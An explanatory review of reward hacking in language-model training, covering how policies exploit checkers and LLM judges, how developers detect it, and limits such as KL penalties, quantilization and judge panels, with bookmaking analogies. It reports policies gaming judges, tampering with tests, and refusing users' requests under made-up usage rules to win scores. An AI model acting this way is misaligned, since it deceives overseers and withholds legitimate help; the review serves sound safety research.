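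The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against this checker and a copy of the model against a better one. The better checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list of names would fail. For about 250 steps, the first model's answers did equally well under both checkers. Its reward from the faulty checker then kept rising while its score under the better one levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy showed almost no gap. Neither this checker nor Zhang's tests were learned models, but the contrast supports the idea that training amplifies a mistake only if it is reusable.

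### Larger policies and other tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure on one small policy, with planted patterns, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They list the use of one small policy as a limitation because a larger policy may find exploits outside the 14 kinds. No one has published a test of the exposure score on a much larger policy, so the evidence about scale comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

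Huang and colleagues show that a policy can find an exploit without planted examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a rule-based checker, and a language model reviewed the answers that the rules rejected. Fine-tuning this second checker raised the share of correct answers it recognized among those rejected from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. The policy trained with the fine-tuned checker learned to exploit it, while the policy trained with the less accurate original did not. At its best point, the first policy averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the second. Lyu and colleagues' figures show that the fine-tuned checker accepted empty answers far more often than the original, which may explain why it was exploited.

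Planted examples may also be more realistic than they seem, because developers often fine-tune a model on another model's outputs, which can include cheating. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 1.2% of such outputs contained attempts to tamper with a test. Two of the six models fine-tuned on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without that fine-tuning, two of eight models still learned to cheat eventually.

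Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and found the same pattern. Random errors delayed learning, the polite opening word held accuracy down, and the name of the programming language led to collapse. This experiment also used artificial errors and an arithmetic task.

Helff and colleagues found that, among released models, a larger model listed trains instead of finding a rule less often, but more computation made this trick more common. On 1,000 of the train problems, GPT-5 used it 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano used it 368 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting but did so more than 80 times at its highest. More than 90% of all cases came from the harder half of the problems, which fits the finding that exploits do best where honest answers rarely succeed. These models have since been superseded. Their developers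 haven't disclosed exactly how they trained them, so the figures can't show which checker led the models to learn the trick.

The survey found the same gaps across the field. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

One exception comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Meta trained an agent to carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages and a calendar. Fixed rules checked most of what the agent did, and a language model judged free text such as the wording of a message. The agent learned to exploit the judge on search tasks, where it only had to find a fact and send it to the user. It filled its message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted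 it. The exploit may have appeared on these tasks because the others usually required several actions that the fixed rules could check exactly.

The paper gives neither the size of the policy nor the frequency of the exploit. The exploit's gradual growth in complexity still complicates any prediction based on exposure. Lyu and colleagues could count their 14 patterns in advance because they had planted them and knew what to look for. The finished form of this exploit may never have appeared in the starting policy's outputs, and its measured exposure would then have been zero.

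## How can an overseer tell that it is being exploited?

The overseer's scores rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting a mistake, so a developer needs another way to catch exploits that first appear during training. Dealers and bookmakers have a similar problem, because a customer's profits may be due to luck. They get an answer sooner than they would from profits alone by comparing the price the customer took with a later, better-informed price.

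### The price after the trade

Suppose the midpoint between a share's bid and ask is £10.00, and a dealer sells at £10.02. If the customer knows nothing special, the midpoint a minute later will still be £10.00 on average, so the dealer is 2p ahead. If the midpoint is usually £10.05 a minute after a particular customer buys, the dealer is losing 3p a share to that customer.

The result depends on how long the dealer waits. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) studies 462,023 euro–dollar trades by six clients of one broker. It calls a trade toxic if the client could have closed it at a profit within a set time. The share of toxic trades was 6.6% with a limit of one second and 71% with a limit of 70 seconds. Chance alone would produce a large rise, because the exchange rate only has to favour the client for a moment. However, the ranking of clients also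 changed, and the client with the highest share at one second had the lowest at 70. Using a single waiting time can therefore be misleading. The US markets regulator, the SEC, requires reports on a similar measure at several waiting times, from under 100 microseconds to five minutes.

A dealer can also measure its losses from the wrong starting price. Some customers profit by watching a faster exchange and buying before the dealer updates its quote. Their whole advantage exists at the moment of the trade, and the faster exchange's price is as likely to fall afterwards as to rise. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* therefore looks for the loss in the trade price, not in later price moves.

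On an exchange that hides customers' identities, a dealer can only estimate the overall share of informed trading. One estimate, called PIN, uses the number of purchases and sales each day. Noise traders buy and sell in roughly equal numbers, but informed traders mostly trade on the same side, so a lopsided day suggests that informed traders were active. Suppose a normal day has 100 purchases and 100 sales, and one day in five has 50 extra orders on one side. Informed orders then average 10 a day out of 210, or 4.8%.

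A faster version, VPIN, measures the imbalance in successive blocks of trading volume. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN's forecasting power came largely from its correlation with how heavily people were trading, though its inventors deny this. Orders can also be lopsided when one uninformed customer splits a large order into many small ones. A developer who watched for one kind of output becoming dominant would face the same ambiguity, since a policy that has learned a good method will also repeat it.

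### Closing-line value

Bookmakers compare the odds a customer took with the closing line, the final odds before the event. Closing-line value is the percentage by which the customer's odds were better. The closing line is a good benchmark because average closing odds predict results accurately, as Kaunitz and colleagues found for football.

Suppose two tennis players are evenly matched, and the closing line returns £1.91 for a winning £1 bet on either. Three customers bet on the same player at different times.

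| Return taken on a winning £1 bet | Closing-line value | Expected profit per £1 staked |
|---|---|---|
| £1.91 | 0% | −4.5p |
| £2.00 | 4.7% | 0p |
| £2.10 | 9.9% | 5p |

A customer who regularly gets the odds in the last row will make money, but it takes many bets to detect this from their profits. The result of each bet varies by about £1 either way, so the gap between this customer's average profit and that of the customer in the first row takes about 490 bets to reach two standard errors. Closing-line value varies much less. If it varies by 20 percentage points from bet to bet (an invented but generous figure), about 16 bets are enough.

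The second row shows that a customer can beat the closing line without making a profit. Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* compares odds from American bookmakers on 3,670 professional basketball games with the closing line and sorts them into ten equal groups. Five groups had positive closing-line value, but three of those made no profit. One group beat the closing line by an average of 5% but made only 0.2%, because the bookmakers' margin of about 4.5% took the rest. Closing-line value is therefore better evidence that a customer knows something than that the customer is costing the bookmaker money.

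Bookmakers describe their practice similarly. *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025) quotes a veteran bookmaker who considers beating the line more important in the short term than winning the bet. Fanatics told the Massachusetts regulator that nearly half of its limited customers were losing money when it limited them. FanDuel said it still accepts bets from limited customers and learns from their patterns (Massachusetts Gaming Commission minutes, 2024).

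### Checking a sample of accepted outputs

An overseer has no closing line, so the developer has to create a substitute. The obvious one is to have an expert or a stronger model, for example, check a random sample of the outputs the overseer accepted. The developer repeats this at intervals during training and tracks what share of the sample is wrong. The comparison with closing-line value is an inference, but Gupta and Joshi recommend a similar check, in which the developer measures a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

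If a share w of accepted outputs is wrong and the sample contains n of them, the standard error of the estimate is

√(w(1 − w)/n)

With 400 outputs and a wrong share of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between about 7% and 13%. If a later sample of 400 gives 15%, the rise is probably real, because it is slightly more than two standard errors of the difference between the samples. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with the same confidence would take nearly 2,000 outputs in each sample.

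Serious exploitation is much easier to detect. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, the share of accepted outputs that were wrong rose from 13% to 76%, an increase that a sample of 40 would reveal. Gupta and Joshi describe a real training run that treated the policy's own majority answer as correct. Reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

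An exploit is hardest to find when it is still rare. If it makes up one in a thousand accepted outputs, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. At one in a hundred, the chance is under 2%. Even when the sample contains a few examples, they barely change the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so reviewers should also record why the overseer accepted each wrong output. Several mistakes of the same kind are more worrying than the same number of unrelated ones, because training can amplify a reusable trick.

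The developer should also use the same prompts each time, since a change in prompt difficulty could otherwise look like exploitation. The sample of outputs must be random. The highest-scoring outputs are useful for finding exploits but would give a misleading estimate of how common exploits are.

### Exploitation under a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a reference check to track exploitation during training. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. A judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. One copy of the policy trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

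Every 25 steps, they took the policy's answers to 300 test questions and asked three more capable models whether each answer met each criterion. This panel never affected the rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues define the exploitation rate as

weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the judge credited the current answer with meeting it but did not credit the answer from 25 steps earlier. The rate is the share of newly credited weight that the panel unanimously rejects, so if the panel rejects 39 out of a total weight of 100, the rate is 39%. The measure excludes criteria that the judge was already crediting, so it focuses on what the policy has just learned.

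| Subject and judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in wrong credits. If wrong credits stay at 39 while correct ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39% to 65% because the policy has stopped improving. The rest of the evidence still points to exploitation. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the policy trained against the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, between steps 200 and 450, while the policy trained against the strong judge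 kept nearly all of its gain. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak medical judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, and found three kinds of mistake in similar numbers. The judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, read in a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something related but less specific. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar kinds of output would probably have missed these mistakes, because none of them required strange outputs like a lone punctuation mark.

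Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because all three panel members had to reject a criterion. That is true only if the panel is right when its members agree. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts. The strong judge matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.1 in science and 80.2 in medicine. Some of the 15–28% that looks like exploitation of the strong judge may therefore be panel error. The contrast with the weak judge, which scored 74.5 and 76.3, is more convincing, though the researchers trained only one policy in each condition.

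### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three expensive models has to judge every criterion at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper signal. They added the rubric to the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the policy considered those same answers with and without the rubric in view. The "self-internalization gap" is

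average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the per-token averages (a token is a word or part of a word) are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, so the gap is −0.4. If training raises the first average to −0.6 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap becomes −0.1. A gap closer to zero means the policy answers without the rubric more like it does when told exactly what to include. If the judge's scores keep rising but the gap stops closing, the policy is probably earning rewards in some other way.

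In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened, while the judge's scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end. The point where the gap was closest to zero was always within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The developer can recognize that point only after it has passed, so they need saved copies of the policy to go back to.

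The signal works because the policy can follow the criteria better than the weak judge can enforce them. Even before training, the policy scored 0.75 out of 1 in medicine when it could see the rubric, higher than it ever scored without the rubric. The answers it wrote with the rubric remained good throughout training, so the standard of comparison didn't deteriorate. A bookmaker can't look up how likely a customer would be to place the same bet with different instructions.

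### Why an accuracy test goes out of date

The weak judges' agreement rates in the table were measured on the untrained policy's answers. Training changes the policy's mistakes, and the judges may find the new ones harder to recognize. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a result from this paper in which a verifier rejected far fewer wrong answers when a stronger model produced them.

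The verifier, a 72-billion-parameter model, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 83% of those by a stronger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

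A verifier's false-positive rate can rise even as the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls. Suppose the weaker model is right 40% of the time, the stronger one is right 85% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both. About 34% of the weaker model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 13% of the stronger model's. But a developer who had tested the verifier only on the weaker model, and assumed that its false-positive rate would stay at 32%, would have expected under 6% of the stronger model's accepted answers to be wrong.

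Zhou and colleagues compared two separate models rather than one policy before and after training, and neither model had trained against the verifier. The decline in their experiment therefore came from mistakes that were harder to detect, not from exploitation, though both could happen together in training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured how static tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and they treat the decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that can see the correct answer.

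### When the reference check is wrong

Bookmakers can test the closing line against match results, but a reference check is usually just another judgement, and a larger sample doesn't correct its errors. Suppose 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, and the reference check misses 20% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The measured share of wrong outputs will be 12.5%. If ordinary mistakes raise the true share to 30%, the measured share will rise to 27.5%, so the developer will still see most of the change. But if the increase comes entirely from an exploit that the reference check also misses, the measured share will fall to 11.5%, and the developer will see a slight improvement even though the true share has tripled.

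*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which checking against a reference judge revealed exploitation. The reference, a "gold-standard" judge (GPT-OSS-120B), labeled examples for training smaller judges and later evaluated policies trained against them. Policies trained against smaller judges that gave a score immediately got rising scores from those judges but falling scores from the gold-standard judge.

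Other small judges had learned to write out their reasoning before giving a score, and policies trained against them also scored very well with the gold-standard judge. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies were refusing users' requests, citing made-up usage rules, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. This fooled the gold-standard judge even though the researchers had added instructions to protect it against manipulative outputs. The same approach fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

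The gold-standard judge was exploited even though it had not rewarded these policies directly, so keeping a reference check out of training is not enough to protect it. The smaller judges had learned from its written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. A reference check is more useful if its mistakes differ from the overseer's, which is hard to ensure when both are language models. People who read even a few of the refusals would have noticed the problem.

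A reference check can also miss problems that the rubric leaves out, even if the rubric is applied correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or other undesirable content.

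If an answer is poor but actually meets the rubric's criteria, a developer can't detect the problem from the exploitation rate. The self-internalization gap doesn't help either, because it measures progress towards the same rubric. The developer would have to ask reviewers who haven't seen the rubric whether some of the sampled outputs are any good.

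## Do limits on optimization work as stake limits do?

A stake limit caps a bookmaker's losses from pricing errors it hasn't found yet, and developers can limit optimization for the same reason. The four main ways to do this each cap something different.

| Limit | What it caps |
|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | How far the policy moves from its starting point |
| A small n in best-of-n, or few resubmissions | How many attempts the overseer judges |
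| Reward clipping | How much reward a single output can earn |
| Quantilization (picking at random from the top-scoring fraction) | How many times more likely any output can become |

### Distance from the starting policy

KL divergence compares the probability of each output under the trained policy, π, with its probability under the starting policy, π₀:

KL = Σ π(output) × log(π(output)/π₀(output))

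The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours outputs that were rare before training. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Early stopping uses no penalty and instead ends training before the divergence gets large.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, because it changes which outputs users see. It is about

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if the policy already gives the highest-scoring answer half the time, best-of-1,000 almost always returns that answer, and the true divergence is only log 2, or 0.7 nats.

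The classic measurements of how far a policy can safely move come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of outputs that the gold model had labeled by preference. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

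The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger proxy has a smaller β, so the gold score declines later and more gently. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and n is about 150. The gold score has risen by 1.00 at that point, and the gain is still 0.95 at best-of-1,000 and 0.66 at best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

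Reinforcement learning can lose the gain faster. The gain falls back to zero at 2.7 times the distance d at which it peaks, and without a penalty d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula holds that far, a policy that peaks at step 1,000 will have lost its entire gain by about step 2,700.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At a given distance, the penalized policies got higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but the same gold scores. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting point, much as stopping it early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

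Some developers have since dropped the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that it slows training and that recent models have been trained on rule-based rewards without it. Liu and colleagues left it out of their experiments with LLM judges because it hadn't improved the results. Lyu and colleagues also trained without a penalty, so we can't tell from their experiments whether one would have prevented the exploits they recorded.

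### What a KL limit slows down

A KL limit restrains outputs that were rare at the start, both good and bad. The table gives the smallest KL divergence each change requires if all other outputs become less common by the same proportion.

| Change in the policy's outputs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary problem: correct answers rise from 30% to 90% | 0.79 |
| Ordinary problem: an exploit rises from 1% to 50% | 1.61 |
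| Hard problem: correct answers rise from 1% to 50% | 1.61 |
| Hard problem: an exploit rises from 5% to 50% | 0.83 |

A limit of 1 nat works well on the ordinary problem because it leaves room for the improvement but not for the exploit. On the hard problem, the same limit rules out the improvement and still allows the exploit. Hard problems are also where Lyu and colleagues found exploitation, so a KL limit may be least effective on the problems where a developer most needs it.

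Li and colleagues' filter result implies that, in the ideal case with yes/no verdicts, a penalty of any strength holds back correct answers and accepted exploits by the same factor.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A policy can also stay close to its starting point and still get most of its reward from errors. Suppose an overseer overrates one kind of output by x points. To raise its average score by 10 points, the policy has to produce that kind 10/x of the time. The KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were at the start.

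| Points overrated (x) | Share of outputs needed | KL if the starting probability is 1/x² | KL if the starting probability is e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

In the third column, the overseer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. The policy can then get the same reward with less and less KL divergence by producing outputs that are more overrated, but less often. In the last row, 99.9% of its outputs are the same as before, so the policy is no better than at the start. In the fourth column, the errors are light-tailed, and extreme outputs are so rare at the start that using them always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence.

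Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet have no higher true value. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true value arbitrarily high.

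Kwa and colleagues did not see the danger in the two open reward models they tested. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but its probability under the starting policy was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. But these were small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. They also point out that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, since the policies in their proof are only one way to get a high score.

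### Capping the reward for each output

Kwa and colleagues propose a bounded or light-tailed reward, which a developer can get by clipping. If the maximum reward is 5, an output that the overseer overrates by 10,000 points earns no more than one that deserves a 5. The cap has to apply to each output, since their analysis suggests that capping the average reward would leave the problem in place. But with a cap on each output, an answer that deserves a 7 earns the same as one that deserves a 5, so training stops rewarding improvement beyond that point.

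Bookmakers also set maximum payouts, which limit the loss on one bet but not the total loss from a thousand small ones. Most of the exploits in earlier sections resemble the small bets. A yes/no verdict already limits the reward for each output to 1, and Liu and colleagues' judges could give at most 9, yet policies exploited both. GRPO also limits each output's training weight, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight, the weight can't exceed 2.47, however high the output's score.

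Limits on each training step have the same weakness. Lyu and colleagues used a common form of clipping that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in a single update. An output that became 28% more common with each update would go from 1% to over 50% after 16. Limiting each gain can therefore delay an exploit that works repeatedly, but only a limit on the total gain would contain it.

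### Capping the number of attempts

Drawing more outputs gives an overseer more chances to make a mistake. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The accuracy of this method cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, however many attempts the model makes. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed stricter ones. Many of them could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, even with unlimited retries.

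More attempts can also do harm. Suppose a policy faces 70 easy problems and 30 hard ones. Each attempt at an easy problem is correct 80% of the time, and the overseer rejects the rest. Each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being wrong but accepted. A correct answer earns 1 point, and an accepted wrong answer loses 4.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total points |
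|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 67.8 | 2.3 | 58.4 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 3.4 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 33.9 |
| 100 | 76.0 | 23.9 | −19.5 |

The second attempt is worthwhile because many easy problems are still unsolved. By the third attempt, almost all the remaining problems are hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is wrong four times out of five. This is close to adverse selection in Akerlof's sense, because the problems resubmitted most often are those on which the overseer's approval is least reliable.

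Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, and when the harm was great enough, it was zero. These figures ignore the cost of computing, so the limit comes entirely from the tests' mistakes. Their tests never rejected a correct program, whereas a learned overseer sometimes would.

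*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose n. It argues that as n grows, true value either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that point. The argument is right if true value rises with the overseer's score up to some level and falls beyond it. With several exploits at different score levels, there could be more than one peak. HedgeTune also needs true scores for a sample of outputs, so it depends on a reference check.

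HedgeTune can also tune a softer kind of selection, in which an output's chance of being returned is proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 1 and three outputs scoring 1, 2 and 3, the chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. A lower λ makes these chances more equal, which reduces the advantage of an output with an inflated score.

### Picking at random from the top

Quantilization goes further and ignores differences among the best outputs. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing, according to MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of what the starting policy would produce. With q = 0.1, a developer could draw 1,000 outputs, rank them by the overseer's score and pick one of the top 100 at random.

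This can make no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the starting policy's expected harm

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's outputs are exploits and each does £100 of damage, an average of £1 per output. With q = 0.1, the expected damage is at most £10 per output, even if the overseer ranks every exploit at the top. With q = 0.01, the bound is £100, which is no protection because every output could be an exploit.

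Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because it can return an output only if one of the n draws produced it. But a 0.1-quantilizer's choice averages the 95th percentile of the overseer's scores, compared with the 91st for best-of-10, so the quantilizer gets higher scores for the same worst case. A KL limit gives no such guarantee. In the table on heavy tails, 0.08 nats was enough to make an output 10,000 times as common.

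Quantilization would also have helped in the earlier example, where the overseer was unreliable on 1% of outputs and best-of-1,000 returned outputs with an average true value of −0.2. A random pick averages 1.2 from the top tenth and 1.4 from the top hundredth, but −0.7 from the top thousandth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until it suddenly fails. It also asks where a trusted starting distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk.

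The bound assumes that the starting policy's average hidden harm is small and that the score can underrate an output by only a limited amount. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes both assumptions explicit. Without the second, large hidden benefits in some outputs could cancel large hidden harms in others, and a small average harm would not limit the harm in the top tenth. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly finds that an agent that picks at random among high-reward states does well if only a small fraction of all states have corrupt rewards.

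Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and on all three tasks they outperformed agents that maximized a flawed reward. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, did much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations.

Repetition weakens the guarantee. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One likely reason is that the factors multiply, so ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the starting behaviour. Repeatedly fine-tuning a policy on the top tenth of its own outputs would compound in the same way. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming a limit on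 the expected cost of the starting behaviour as a whole.

### Limits for everyone and limits for suspects

British bookmakers leave about 96% of accounts unrestricted, whereas a KL penalty applies to everything a policy learns. A KL penalty is more like the low maximum stake on a newly opened market, where bookmakers also turn away harmless bets until they raise the limit.

A developer could follow the same rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its overseer. In their model, the largest possible improvement is

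σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons that trained the overseer, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may exploit the overseer instead. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

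In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable improvement grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing outputs. They have not yet tested the rule by training a policy or using human preferences.

Restricting only suspect outputs would not limit genuine improvement, but the developer needs a way to identify them. Length is an obvious sign, since reward models often favour long answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not fix over-optimization and might have made it worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of outputs that are unusual for the policy before choosing the best of n, which could also penalize an unusually good answer.

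Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often depend on details such as formatting, so a small change loses the reward, whereas the reward for a good answer is less fragile. Their method therefore penalizes the size of the gradient during training, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change. The policy can still move far from its starting point, as long as it avoids regions where the reward changes steeply.

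In one run, a small policy solved school mathematics problems for a judge that could see the right answers. The gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. With the new penalty, its accuracy didn't collapse. Ackermann and colleagues report better results than with a KL penalty across several kinds of task, which makes this the most promising evidence for a targeted limit. But they don't show that the method avoids exploits that are insensitive to small changes. A judge that accepts almost any empty answer may have exploits of that kind.

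Under a targeted limit, training can also favour versions of the exploit that escape it. Suppose exploits are 1% of outputs, the overseer accepts 90% of them, and a filter removes the reward from nine of the exploit's ten equally common forms. Rewarded exploits fall from 0.9% to 0.09% of outputs, but the tenth form still earns a reward 90% of the time. If the overseer accepts a third of all outputs, that rate is well above average, so training will continue to favour the tenth form, though from a much lower starting point. A bookmaker faces a similar problem when a restricted customer bets through a cousin's account, but the customer has to find another account to use, while random variation in the policy's outputs may produce the tenth form.

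## Do several overseers, or a discount for doubt, reduce exploitation?

A developer who wants to restrict only suspect outputs could use extra overseers to identify them. If three overseers each accept 10% of bad outputs and their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But if half of each overseer's mistakes fall in a shared blind spot that covers 5% of bad outputs, all three accept slightly more than 5%. Adding a hundred more overseers with the same blind spot would not reduce this below 5%.

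A panel also changes which mistakes earn rewards. The shared blind spot accounts for half of the accepted bad outputs with one of these judges, and 99.7% with all three if their other mistakes are independent. Training therefore leads the policy to exploit errors that the judges have in common.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Suppose k judges have errors of the same size, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Their average is then as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent judges:

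effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If nine judges are worth two votes, then 1 + 8ρ = 4.5, so the correlation ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ, or about 2.3 votes.

In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, a single judge chose an output with an average true value of 2.3 and overrated it by the same amount. Nine independent judges would choose an output with an average true value of 3.1 and overrate it by 0.3. If the nine judges' errors were correlated enough to make them equivalent to only two independent judges, they would choose an output with an average true value of 2.6 and overrate it by 1.3.

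Gupta and Joshi cite a real panel with these numbers, from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 2.0 votes.

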